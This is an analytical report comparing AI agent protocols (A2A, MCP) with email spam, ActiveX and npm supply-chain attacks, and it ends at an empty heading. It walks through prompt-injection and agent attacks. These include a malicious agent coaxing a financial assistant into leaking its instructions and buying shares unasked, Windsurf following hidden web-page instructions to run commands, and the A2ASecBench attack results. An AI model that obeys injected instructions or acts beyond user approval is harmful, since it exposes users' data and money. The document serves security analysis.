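Several people want agents to use email itself. On an IETF mailing list in August 2025, Adam Sobieski proposed letting one person's agent email another's, for example to arrange a meeting and ask how to continue over A2A. In *Re: Structured Email and AI Agents*, Levine (2025) saw no need for special addresses or message labels. The receiving agent could read the mail, answer it and file it under "Already Handled". Sobieski (2025) later suggested on a World Wide Web Consortium list that people could introduce their agents through email attachments that work like digital business cards.

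Primitive's *It Was Always Email* is more enthusiastic. It argues that email is universal, belongs to no single company and carries anything, and that institutions rely on it because an address is a durable way to reach someone ("Addressability trumped all else"). The post reads partly as a pitch for a new kind of email infrastructure. It also imagines agents multiplying the world's roughly 400 billion daily emails by 10 to 100, but the surviving text says little about who would filter them.

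rookdaemon (2026), in *Agents Don't Have Email*, a post in an agent's voice, describes the present difficulty. To reach another agent on the same hardware, the author needs registered cryptographic identities, a working relay, confirmed records of the other party and a shared message format. This is a nuisance, but the same friction keeps strangers out. Removing it would bring agents closer to the openness that made email both useful and easy to abuse.

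*Agents Need a Public Square* (Asimov's Addendum, June 2026) makes the most direct comparison between A2A and email. It argues that A2A "closely resembles how email works" because both carry messages from one party to another, tie identity to an internet domain and offer no good way to find a stranger. It focuses mainly on discovery rather than security, and proposes letting agents broadcast requests to a whole network.

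If the comparison holds, agents will receive unsolicited messages in bulk, and some senders will impersonate organisations that the recipients trust. Recipients will start to judge senders by reputation. Eventually a few large providers will decide whose messages get through.

### Impersonation over A2A

A2A starts with a domain check that SMTP lacked. A client fetches a hotel's agent card from the hotel's own website, and the site's certificate confirms the domain. An email recipient had to trust the address the sender gave. Asimov's Addendum says an agent at airbnb.com inherits the trust people have in that domain, much as an email from irs.gov does. This comparison overstates how far email could be trusted, because anyone could write irs.gov in the "From" line until DMARC gave receivers a way to check.

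The protection is weaker when the card comes from a registry, or when the hotel has to identify whoever is contacting it. Signed cards would help in the first case, but the A2A specification makes signing optional. A card may also require no authentication from callers. *An Agent Found Me* (timetobuildbob, 2026) praises a card with "No auth. No keys" that tells other agents to open an issue on GitHub, a site for sharing code. (The post credits the card format to Anthropic, though the file path it gives is A2A's.) This seems reasonable for an agent that only answers questions in public, but it would be reckless for one with access to a bank account.

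A signed agent card, like a signed email, can identify the sender but doesn't show that the sender is honest. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. It connected a financial assistant, which held a user's portfolio, to a malicious research assistant over A2A. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of innocent-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's conversation history.

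In a second test, the research assistant slipped in instructions to buy shares, and the financial assistant bought ten without asking the user. The news summary arrived as expected both times. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only that summary.

This attack is closer to a confidence trick than to spam, because a malicious agent can hold a conversation and adapt to each reply, while a spam message gets one chance. Unit 42 says the attack reveals no flaw in A2A and would affect any protocol that retains earlier turns. It recommends signed cards against impersonation but acknowledges that they cannot stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. It considers human approval of sensitive actions, given through a channel the model cannot influence, the most effective defence. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems, but it says it has not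 seen the attack in the wild.

### What A2ASecBench measured

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested A2A more systematically. Using the protocol's official sample code, they built a system in which a host agent passes a user's requests through three clients to three remote agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance and tried six attacks on each version. They then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which screens messages, in front of the system.

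| Attack | What the attacker does | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card spoofing | Publishes cards that resemble a genuine one | 82–83% | Not reported |
| Capability cloaking | Registers an agent with functions its card omits | 100% | Not reported |
| Half-open task flooding | Opens many tasks and never supplies the requested input | 100% | 85–91% |
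| Cycle overflow | Makes agents pass work around in a loop | 100% | 66–73% |
| Agent-side request forgery | Sends a link that makes an agent fetch private data | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document containing a hidden script | 100% | 91–94% |

In the spoofing test, the researchers showed a model one genuine card among ten imitations and counted a success for the attacker whenever the model failed to identify the genuine one. Several models, all from 2025 or earlier, failed 82% of the time on average, which is only a little better than the 91% expected from random guessing. Grok 4 did best. The result suggests that reading a card is a poor way to verify identity, as reading an email's "From" line was. It does not show how well identity checks would work with signed cards, which Li and colleagues recommend as part of the remedy.

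Some of the 100% rates also follow from how the researchers defined success. Script injection counted as successful once a document with a marker string reached the client agent, whether or not any browser ran the script. Capability cloaking counted as successful if the system failed to notice the hidden functions, and A2A is designed to keep an agent's internal workings private. The damage from cloaking is more informative than its success rate. With one cloaked agent present, the system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, and by about 0.17 in travel and 0.21 in finance.

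Task flooding is the attack most like bulk spam because it relies on volume rather than deception. Each unanswered request for input leaves a task open and uses capacity. The guardrail barely helped, probably because each message looks harmless on its own. Li and colleagues recommend limiting how many unfinished tasks one caller may hold open. Mail servers have long limited senders in a similar way, but the method requires telling callers apart.

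Five of the six attacks worked every time on a second agent protocol, ANP, and the sixth, spoofing, worked 98% of the time, so the weaknesses aren't unique to A2A. However, sample code is usually written to teach a protocol, and companies may add protections before deploying it. The benchmark shows that A2A does not supply those protections by itself, but not how many live systems lack them.

### Spam among agents so far

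Actual spam from agents is rarer and milder than these tests might suggest. On Christmas Day 2025, the programmer Rob Pike received an unsolicited thank-you email from an agent in AI Village, an experiment in which a nonprofit gives groups of agents open-ended goals. Nobody had reviewed the email before the agent sent it. Pike was furious, though the email was polite. It was spam by Vixie's definition, but it went to a person and didn't try to steal anything.

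In March 2026 another AI Village agent found the card that timetobuildbob describes and got in touch to ask about running an agent. The recipient's blog describes these as "good questions" and the exchange of knowledge as friendly. Early email users also received mostly friendly messages.

The broadcast networks that Asimov's Addendum favours may be more exposed. The article concedes that a social network full of agents is a large target for prompt injection and cites Moltbook, one such network, as proof, but gives no figures. One confirmed theft involving agents and email, by the postmark-mcp package in 2025, came through a software registry rather than a message. As of December 2026 there appears to be no public report of bulk spam, or of a worm like Morris II, spreading between agents over A2A.

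This is weak evidence of how secure A2A is, because there are few agents to spam. Asimov's Addendum counted just 100 publicly reachable agents in what it took to be the largest A2A registry, compared with about 3,000 remote MCP servers in another catalogue. Companies may run many more agents privately, but strangers cannot message those. Bulk spam took over a decade to become a serious problem for SMTP, so A2A is too young to test the prediction about unsolicited messages. The prediction about impersonation is supported only by laboratory evidence.

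Sender reputation has barely begun to develop among agents. It requires a stable identity, which a signed agent card could provide, and enough traffic for recipients to compare their experiences with a sender. Email operators also had to agree on who was responsible for what. After spam and worms had spread through independent mail services, Hutzler, Crocker and colleagues wrote recommendations for the IETF to improve "lines of accountability" between them. A2A defines no shared blocklist or complaint system. A good record would also predict less about an agent's future behavior than about a mail server's, because a single poisoned document could suddenly make a reliable agent act against its correspondents.

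Accounts of email disagree about how concentrated it is. Asimov's Addendum describes both email and A2A as direct connections with nothing in between "to be trusted, paid, or asked for permission". The protocols are designed to work that way, but Farley, who writes for the newsletter service Buttondown, says that running one's own mail server is now unrealistic even for technical people and that the gatekeepers are "effectively unavoidable". Each added spam check made it harder to operate a small mail server, while large providers saw more mail and could filter it better.

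The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Who Controls Whether Your AI Agents Can Be Found* warns of similar consolidation in the services that help agents find each other. It proposes building on the internet's existing domain name system, which no vendor owns. That might keep the directory open, but email has relied on the same system since the 1980s and became concentrated anyway. Google and Yahoo could enforce their 2024 rules because senders who ignored them risked losing access to a large share of the world's inboxes. Nobody has that power over A2A yet, but if a few platforms come to host most agents, they will be able to require signed cards and to shut out their competitors.

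## ActiveX and browser plugins

ActiveX, which Microsoft introduced in 1996, let a web page send a program to run on the visitor's computer. It is the nearest precedent for local MCP servers, because those are also programs that people get from strangers and run on their own machines.

### Programs inside web pages

Web pages in the mid-1990s could do little more than show text and pictures. Plugins were add-on programs that played video, displayed documents or ran games inside a page, and Flash and Java became the best known. Microsoft's version, the ActiveX control, was ordinary Windows code, like a word processor. Internet Explorer 3.0, released in August 1996, could download a control and start it while loading a page.

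The control then had all the rights of the user. It could read or delete files, start other programs and contact any machine on the internet. Java applets of the time ran in a sandbox, which kept them away from the user's files but also limited what they could do.

Microsoft relied on digital signatures and user approval, rather than a sandbox, to secure ActiveX controls. Under its Authenticode system, a software publisher bought a certificate from a company such as VeriSign, which checked the publisher's identity. The publisher then used it to sign the control. Internet Explorer verified the signature, showed the publisher's name and asked the user whether to go ahead. The user could also choose to always accept software from that publisher. The idea was that people would judge a control by its publisher's name, as they did with boxed software in a shop.

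In 1996, the programmer Fred McLain showed that a valid signature did not make an ActiveX control safe. His control, Exploder, shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer if the hardware allowed it. McLain signed it with a genuine VeriSign certificate for individuals, which cost about $20. Authenticode correctly identified him as the author, as it was designed to do. VeriSign revoked the certificate, but the first version of Authenticode did not check for revoked certificates.

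In early 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrated on television an ActiveX control that could steal money by adding a transfer to the list of pending payments in Quicken, a personal-finance program. When the user next went online to pay bills and entered the bank's security codes, Quicken would send the extra transfer with the rest. The control did not need the codes because it used Quicken as a confused deputy. Quicken had the authority to pay, and any program running as the user could add to its list.

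Microsoft argued in its defence that users could refuse code from people they didn't know. But users then had to predict a program's behaviour from its author's name. Refusing unknown authors also didn't protect users from bugs in controls shipped by honest companies. A malicious page could load and exploit a flawed control that the user had accepted years earlier, and the control's signature would still be valid.

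### How browsers got rid of plugins

Microsoft first dealt with dangerous ActiveX controls one at a time, using kill bits. A kill bit is a Windows setting that stops Internet Explorer from loading a particular control. Microsoft could send one to all its users in a regular update, no matter who had written the control, but only after someone had found the problem.

The method became harder to use in July 2009, when Microsoft disclosed flaws in its Active Template Library, code it gave developers for building controls. Controls from many companies had inherited the flaws, and each company had to check and rebuild its own. Microsoft repaired the library and changed Internet Explorer to block known attacks on controls that companies had not yet rebuilt.

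Microsoft also improved its prompts. From 2004, Windows XP stopped web pages from opening the installation dialog without the user asking for it, and in 2006 Internet Explorer 7 disabled most controls already on a machine until the user approved them. Browsers then added sandboxes. Internet Explorer on Windows Vista ran with reduced rights from 2007, and Google's Chrome, launched in 2008, confined the code that handled each page. Chrome at first had to leave plugins outside its sandbox because they were designed to run with full access to the computer.

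The lasting remedy was to remove ActiveX and plugins from browsers. Microsoft launched its Edge browser without ActiveX in July 2015, and Chrome dropped its old plugin interface that September. Firefox dropped support for all plugins except Flash in 2017, and Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer on most versions of Windows 10 in June 2022, although Edge keeps a compatibility mode that lets companies run old ActiveX controls.

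It took months to demonstrate the danger and about 19 years to start removing the mechanism. Removal was possible because a handful of companies controlled the browsers and could update them automatically. They had also built replacements that let a page play video or run compiled code inside the browser's own sandbox. The old technology lasted longer where people depended on it. South Korean banks and government sites had built their security around ActiveX and were still working to get rid of it in the late 2010s.

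### Firoozye's warning

Ramin Firoozye applied this history to agents in *Toolmageddon*, written after the first MCP developers' summit in May 2025. He thought the industry might be heading for "another ActiveX-like disaster". At the summit he heard experts put off hard questions because it was "early days", while several competing catalogues already listed servers for anyone to install. He complained that few people were asking who had written the servers or what they did once installed.

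Firoozye is just as critical of the proposed safeguards. Microsoft had promised that Windows users would approve each pairing of an AI application with a tool. He says such plans hand responsibility to the user, "the least-informed element of the security chain". People who let an AI write their programs are likely to approve whatever it asks. ActiveX supports this argument, since its prompts also required a judgement that most users couldn't make. It is less relevant to his complaint that there are too many catalogues.

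### ChatGPT plugins

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, came between ActiveX and MCP. A plugin was a web service with a description that the model read when deciding whether to call it. Its code ran on the developer's server and couldn't access the user's files, which removed the main danger of ActiveX.

Remote MCP's *The "S" in Tool Calling stands for Security* collects several other flaws that soon appeared. Salt Labs, the research arm of an API-security company, found weaknesses in how users installed plugins and linked them to their accounts. An attacker could install a plugin on someone's account by getting them to follow a link. In April 2023 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that injected text could make ChatGPT leak a conversation through an image's address, much as EchoLeak later did with Microsoft's Copilot.

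*Remote MCP* concludes that MCP only repeats old problems on a larger scale. That is fair for prompt injection but not for local MCP servers, which run on the user's machine, unlike ChatGPT plugins. Nobody can shut down MCP the way OpenAI shut down those plugins. OpenAI ran the only application that used them, and it ended them all in April 2024, about 13 months after launch.

### The rights of a local MCP server

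| | ActiveX control | ChatGPT plugin | Local MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | User's computer | Developer's server | User's computer |
| What it can reach | Whatever the user can | Data sent to it and accounts linked to it | Usually whatever the user can |
| Approval | Dialog naming the publisher | Installation from OpenAI's store | Depends on the client |
| Signature | Authenticode | None on the code; OpenAI reviewed listings | Not required to start a server |
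| Isolation | None at first; reduced rights from 2007 | Separate machine | None unless someone adds it |
| Who can block it everywhere | Microsoft | OpenAI | Nobody |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project acknowledges in its security policy that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that its software development kits do not defend the client against such a server. The policy leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

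Approval before installation varies among Model Context Protocol clients. According to a proposal on the project's site, the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor show a consent dialog before installing a local server. The proposal would require every client with one-click installation to apply security controls before running the install command. But a typical command only names a package to download and start. A user who reads it learns roughly what an Authenticode dialog would have shown, but without any check of the publisher's identity.

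MCP has an advantage over ActiveX in that somebody normally has to decide to install an MCP server, whereas a web page could offer an ActiveX control to anyone who visited. This protection depends on strangers being unable to make that decision for the user, and OX Security found many cases in which they could.

### What OX Security disclosed

In April 2026 OX Security published the research behind its claim that MCP is unsafe by design. The problem is how a client starts a local server over STDIO, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* sums up as "Execute first, validate second". The official software kit passes a command from the client's settings to the operating system. If the new program is an MCP server, it and the client begin exchanging messages. If not, the client reports an error, but the command has already run.

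This does no harm while the developer writes the command. It becomes dangerous when an application lets someone else supply it, and OX Security's technical account describes several ways in which that happened:

- LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, had a settings page for MCP servers that required no login. OX found more than 915 copies reachable from the internet. It reported the problem on 11 January 2026 and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.
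- Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote MCP connections on its settings page, but its servers still accepted a STDIO command if someone altered the request.
- Flowise, a similar tool, had anticipated the danger and allowed only certain programs. One of those programs could itself run other commands, so the researchers got past the restriction in a single step.
- Windsurf, an AI code editor, could read a web page with hidden instructions, change its own MCP settings and start the attacker's command without asking the user.

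The company says it ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. It puts the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Vaughan (2026), in *The MCP STDIO Remote Code Execution Flaw*, called it the most significant security event since MCP's launch.

OX also tested whether directories of MCP servers would catch a malicious entry. According to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, OX submitted a harmless demonstration to 11 directories. Nine published it without a security review, GitHub rejected it and Cline did not respond. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* takes GitHub's refusal as proof that such checks are possible. The test shows that an attacker could get a malicious server listed, but it did not measure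 how many people would have installed it.

OX asked Anthropic to fix the kits, and Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic telling OX that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security guidance to say that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution and are responsible for securing their own code. LangChain, whose widely used library passes commands to the MCP kit, also called the behaviour expected, and TechTalks reports that Microsoft gave the same answer.

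*Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE* notes that Anthropic had published no statement of its own at that point, and that the often-repeated line about developers having to sanitise input is OX's paraphrase. The sentence ITPro quotes is about a change to a file, which fits a code editor that asks before editing its settings. It doesn't fit LangFlow, where a stranger could send a command to a server without any user's approval. OX reports that Windsurf didn't ask for approval either.

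### Whether this is a flaw in MCP

The best objection comes from Ben Hirschberg, a co-founder of the security company ARMO. In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, Hirschberg (2026) accepts that OX found real bugs in real products but rejects its account of the cause. Many developer tools run commands that they find in a settings file. Jupyter, the notebook program most data scientists use, has started programs this way since about 2015. Visual Studio Code can run a task when someone opens a folder, and North Korean hackers have used this against programmers in fake job interviews. Hirschberg argues that a file containing a command is a flaw only when untrusted input can reach it.

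He then ranks such tools by what must happen before the file can run a command. He places MCP in Claude Desktop and Cursor in the middle, because the user has to approve each server and restart the client. He prefers the approach of direnv, a tool that loads settings for a project folder. It records a fingerprint of the file the user approved and asks again if the file changes. Authenticode also tied approval to particular code, since any change to a control broke its signature, but users could skip later prompts by choosing to trust the publisher.

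Hirschberg does see something new in AI agents. These tools assume that a person looks at the file before a program acts on it, but an agent can now write the file after reading a malicious web page. He says this affects every tool on his list, so changing MCP alone would leave most of the problem in place. He recommends, among other things, watching what programs do while they run, and ARMO sells software that does this.

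Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* calls his argument technically sound but beside the point. It asks whether Anthropic bears some responsibility when project after project makes the same mistake with a kit that Anthropic supplied with this default. The template-library episode of 2009 suggests that it does, because Microsoft did not leave the problem to each control's developers, even though they had shipped the affected code.

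It is less clear that OX's remedies would have worked. OX says that adding a list of permitted commands to the official kits would instantly protect every project that depends on them, but those projects would still have to install the new version, and OX itself bypassed such a list in Flowise. A stricter list, which lets users choose only from complete commands the developer wrote in advance, would be harder to bypass. OX also proposes a setting with an alarming name that developers must switch on before the kit accepts arbitrary commands. A careless developer could still switch it on, but reviewers and scanning tools would easily find the mistake. This seems to be an improvement that would take little effort, and Hirschberg's objection is not a reason to reject it.

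The 200,000 figure is OX's upper limit, and OX doesn't explain in its announcement how it reached that figure from 7,000 public servers. TechTalks reported it as "more than 200,000 public servers". Download counts also overstate use here, and most applications that use the kit may never give a stranger access to the command. SecurityWeek wrote that the research had led to more than ten patched vulnerabilities, but OX's list covered ten products and marked only three as patched. OX reports no theft through any of those products.

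### A web page that reached a local service

OX's cases mostly involve a badly protected settings page or file. In June 2026 Microsoft described an attack called AutoJack that was closer to the original danger of ActiveX, because opening a web page was enough to start a program on the computer. It involved AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's experimental tool for building agents.

AutoGen Studio ran a service on the developer's machine for connecting to MCP servers. The service was meant to accept connections only from pages on that machine. It skipped the login check that protected the rest of the tool, and it took the command for starting an MCP server from the connection request. In a demonstration, a developer asked a browsing agent on the same computer to summarise an attacker's page. A script in the page contacted the local service and opened the Windows calculator within seconds, but a real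 attacker could have started a more harmful program the same way.

Microsoft says a browser under an agent's control counts as local, so its connections pass the check. This explanation isn't entirely convincing, because browsers normally report which site a script came from, wherever the browser is running. Either way, many developer tools leave their local services unprotected on the assumption that only the owner's programs can reach them, and an agent that opens strangers' pages on the same machine undermines that assumption.

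The practical damage was small because Microsoft fixed the code before it reached any published package, so only people who had built the tool from its development version were exposed. An earlier flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, exposed more people. Remote MCP describes how any malicious website could run commands on the machine of a developer who had the tool open on its default port. No agent was involved, which suggests that unprotected local services were already a problem and that browsing agents give attackers another way to reach them.

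### What a sandbox can separate

A browser's sandbox separates web pages from the computer, and its same-origin policy, which dates from the mid-1990s, separates websites from each other. The policy stops a script on one site from reading the user's messages on another without that site's permission, even if the user is logged in to both. An ActiveX control could bypass both barriers because it was an ordinary program.

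In the Hacker News thread on Cross's article, a reader called TeMPOraL argues that MCP can't copy the second barrier. Browsers, the reader says, are designed to prevent web pages that let users combine any services they like, including services that don't exist yet. The companies behind the services don't want such pages either. They prefer to negotiate particular connections among themselves and offer users the result. MCP exists to let users combine services themselves. Applying the browser's rule to it would make it nearly useless, or would leave a few large companies to decide which servers people may run, as they do with phone apps.

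The web is less strict than this suggests. With the user's permission, a browser extension can read many sites at once, and services such as Zapier move data between accounts at different companies. But in those cases someone has decided in advance what data goes where, whereas an agent's model decides this while it is working.

The usual reply is that people can sandbox agents as they sandboxed browsers, and that looks right for the first barrier. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that an MCP server should be able to contact only the remote service it needs, with similar limits on files. Phone apps already work under such limits. A sandboxed weather server could not read the user's passwords from the disk, even if its author were malicious. Some servers would have to change, as plugins did, because their authors assumed the software would have unrestricted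 access.

A sandbox around each server would not have protected the hotel guest, though, because both servers could stay within their limits while the model passed a password-reset code from one to the other. Preventing that requires a rule about using the two servers together, and TeMPOraL's objection applies to such a rule.

So far, clients have done more to obtain consent than to isolate servers. Cantina, a security company, notes that MCP's guidance asks for consent, transparency and sandboxing when setting up a local server. The official kits provide no sandbox, so whether a server is isolated depends on the client and how its owner has configured it. For that reason, Vaughan examines how one client, OpenAI's Codex CLI, launches and governs its servers, rather than whether MCP is safe in general. A client may confine the commands its model writes but still run the servers it starts with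 the user's full rights.

Users can add isolation themselves. Anthropic's early examples included servers running in Docker, which runs programs in containers partly cut off from the rest of the machine. One reader of the Cross thread welcomed this, and another answered that Docker amounts to "download blobs and run them". Microsoft recommends running AutoGen Studio in a container or under an account with few rights, and giving a browsing agent an identity separate from the developer's. These measures are sensible, but they depend on users to protect themselves, as the ActiveX prompts did, and users clicked through those prompts.

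A common requirement may still come. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, says it is working with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers on its recommendations for the protocol. The MCP security interest group's page on the Model Context Protocol site also lists the isolation of STDIO processes as a subject it shares with the group responsible for transports. Even a strict rule would take effect for users only as each client adopted it.

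## npm and PyPI supply-chain attacks

Many local MCP servers are packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, or PyPI, its counterpart for Python. A client that starts one relies on the same download system that attackers have used against programmers for about a decade, so the risk from these servers is partly a continuation of the same problem. Agent skills have their own registries, so for them the earlier attacks are more strictly an analogy.

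### One install, many authors

A package is code that someone publishes for others to use in their programs. Most packages depend on other packages, and the installer fetches them all. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu et al., 2019) measured these dependencies on npm, using data on 676,539 packages up to April 2018. An average package depended directly on only 2.8 others. Including indirect dependencies, installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who could publish new versions of those packages.

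Each npm package could run a script during installation with the user's own permissions. JavaScript puts no barrier between the packages in a running program, so a package for padding text could read the program's passwords. Anyone with an account could publish a package with a single command. Nobody at npm systematically reviewed the code, and the published version did not have to match the source code on the author's GitHub page.

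This trust was concentrated in a small number of maintainers. An attacker who took over 20 well-chosen maintainer accounts could have reached more than half of all packages. Zimmermann and colleagues noted that this concentration also made defense easier, because vetting about 140 maintainers would have halved the risk from hijacked accounts.

### Controls and the attacks that got past them

The first famous failure, in March 2016, began with a dispute over a name rather than an attack. The programmer Azer Koçulu responded by removing 273 of his packages from npm. One was left-pad, eleven lines of code that pad text to a given length. According to the blog nefariousplan, its removal broke React, Babel and the builds of thousands of projects whose developers had never heard of it. npm restored the package within hours and soon limited authors' ability to remove packages that others used.

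In 2017 npm introduced lock files, which record the exact version of every package in a project so that later installs fetch the same versions. This keeps out malicious new releases, but it also keeps out security fixes until someone regenerates the file.

In 2018 a stranger offered to take over the npm package event-stream, and its author, who had lost interest in it, handed over publishing rights. The new maintainer added a dependency with hidden code that stole from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. npm had launched `npm audit` that spring, which compares a project's packages with a list of known vulnerabilities. The list could not include an attack that nobody had noticed, and Zimmermann and colleagues call the tool "insufficient against malware attacks". They also found 1,165 other packages with at least as much reach as event-stream.

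Earlier that year an attacker had hijacked a maintainer's account and released a version of eslint-scope that tried to send local files to a remote server. npm already offered two-factor login, in which users provide a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, but few maintainers used it. npm began requiring it in February 2022, at first only for the maintainers of its top 100 packages. PyPI has required it of everyone since the start of 2024.

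In February 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan described an attack called dependency confusion. Companies often give their private packages names that nobody has registered publicly. Birsan published packages under such names on npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry, with very high version numbers. Many companies' installers checked both the public and private registries and installed the package with the higher version number. His harmless code ran inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and reported back to him. Two-factor login would not have stopped the attack, because Birsan used his own account rather than a stolen one. The remedy was to configure installers to use the correct registry for each package name.

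On 8 September 2025, an email posing as npm support led a maintainer to type his password and two-factor code into a fake site. This let the attacker get past two-factor login and release malicious versions of chalk, debug and 16 other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. Unlike a typed code, a security key tied to the real site's address would not have worked on the fake one.

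The Shai-Hulud worm followed a week later. It searched infected machines for credentials, and if it found an npm publishing token, it released infected versions of the victim's packages. Developers use these tokens for automated releases, which can't wait for someone to enter a code.

Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that the official MCP kit for TypeScript depended indirectly on the packages hijacked on 8 September. Any server built with the kit could have pulled in a compromised version of them. The malicious code was designed to steal cryptocurrency from people using browsers, so it would probably have done little inside an MCP server. A worm like Shai-Hulud in the same packages could have read the user's files.

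GitHub, which owns npm, responded with stricter login rules, changes to publishing tokens and more use of trusted publishing. Under trusted publishing, an automated build proves its identity with a credential that lasts minutes, so there is no long-lived token to steal. npm had also offered signed provenance since 2023, a cryptographic record of the repository and build process that produced a package. It addresses the old problem of published code that doesn't match its public source.

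TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, used these protections. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that every maintainer had two-factor login and that the project had moved to trusted publishing. On 11 May 2026, attackers bypassed them without stealing anyone's password. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance standard, the attackers had planted code in a cache that TanStack's build system reused. When the release process ran, their code took the short-lived credential from the machine's memory and published directly to npm.

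The attack produced 84 malicious packages with valid provenance. CybelAngel counts 42, which would be consistent with two malicious versions of each. The provenance records named the correct repository and workflow because the attack had taken place there. According to SLSA, provenance did not protect anyone. CybelAngel calls the attack the first documented case of its kind on npm. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, describes it as a new wave of Mini Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading worm.

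It happened again within three weeks. On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to get code past review and into the company's build system. The system then published at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance, according to Unit 42. Like the Authenticode signature on an ActiveX control, provenance identifies where software came from, not what it does. It can still expose someone who publishes with stolen credentials from their own laptop, if somebody checks for it.

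### The claim that MCP is npm again

Several writers say that agent developers are repeating npm's history. In early 2026, nefariousplan wrote, "We built an npm in sixty days." SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* lists controls that open-source developers had learned to use, including compulsory two-factor login, signing and provenance, and says that "none of those controls came with" the agent ecosystem. Box, a file-storage company, gives nearly the same list. It expects trouble to come much faster than it did on npm, but it is more hopeful, arguing that developers can adopt the known remedies from the start.

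SecureWorld's statement is wrong about MCP servers on npm. Like any other npm package, they are subject to npm's login rules and malware removal, and they can be published with provenance. The statement was more accurate about skill registries when they opened.

Security Boulevard's *973 MCP Packages, 71% Single-Maintainer* (2026) reports that 71% of MCP packages have a single maintainer and that over half are less than 30 days old, and on that basis compares them to "early npm circa 2015". The 71% is less alarming than it sounds, because Zimmermann and colleagues found an average of 1.35 maintainers per npm package, which means that at least 65% of packages had only one. The packages' age is better evidence, because people have had less time to examine new code.

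nefariousplan also made a forecast. It expected the compromise of one popular MCP server to do as much damage as xz-utils, a widely used compression library in which someone hid a backdoor in 2024, and it gave the industry about six to twelve months to prepare. No case on that scale appears to have become public by December 2026, though the period has not quite run out. The blog sees one important difference from left-pad, whose removal everyone noticed at once because builds failed. A server that steals credentials keeps working normally.

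A second dated version of the claim is that security controls arrive two to four years after the first incidents. Testing this for MCP requires identifying a first incident, and the usual choice is postmark-mcp.

### One line in postmark-mcp

Postmark sends emails such as password resets and invoices for other companies' software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, kept an MCP server for it on GitHub. Another developer copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. In version 1.0.16 he added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to his own address. Nothing looked wrong, because the emails that agents requested still went out.

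Koi, a security company whose software flagged the change, called it the first real-world malicious MCP server. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the update to 17 September 2025. That was just under ten months after MCP's release on 25 November 2024. npm was eight years old when attackers hijacked eslint-scope and event-stream, though it had seen smaller attacks before. The shorter lag for MCP isn't surprising, since the attacker could use an existing registry and method.

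Koi describes the developer as building trust over fifteen clean versions and then betraying it, and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September. If both dates are right, all fifteen clean versions appeared within about two days.

Koi's estimate of the damage is also shaky. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, treated those as 300 organisations, and estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. But The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Automated mirrors and scanners fetch each new version of an npm package, so sixteen releases in quick succession would account for some of those downloads. Nobody seems to know how many people used the package.

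The developer deleted the package from npm without explanation after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September. Tools that consult the database could warn users from that date, nine days after the bad update.

### Rug pulls and unpinned servers

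postmark-mcp was a rug pull, and a common way of configuring MCP servers makes rug pulls easy. An entry in a client's settings file might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "mail": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-mail-mcp@latest"]
    }
  }
}
```

When the client starts, it runs `npx`, npm's tool for downloading and running a package in one step. The `-y` flag approves the installation in advance, and `@latest` requests the newest version. If the author releases a malicious version, the client runs it the next time it starts, without new approval from the user, who approved only the package's name.

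Replacing `@latest` with a number such as `@1.0.15` pins the server to that version. npm does not let anyone reuse a version number, so the author can't change the code published under it. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line.

However, pinning a server does not pin its dependencies. Servers usually accept a range of versions for each dependency, and `npx` installs the newest version in that range. Stacklok notes that the attackers of September 2025 numbered their releases as patches, so even a narrow range would have included them. Stacklok recommends running servers in containers, as its own product does, because a container can hold a fixed copy of everything a server needs.

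A remote server cannot be pinned, because its operator can change it without publishing anything. Willison's suggested warnings about changed tool descriptions would catch some attempts at tool poisoning, but the operator could change what the server does with the data without changing the descriptions.

### Counting malicious skills on ClawHub

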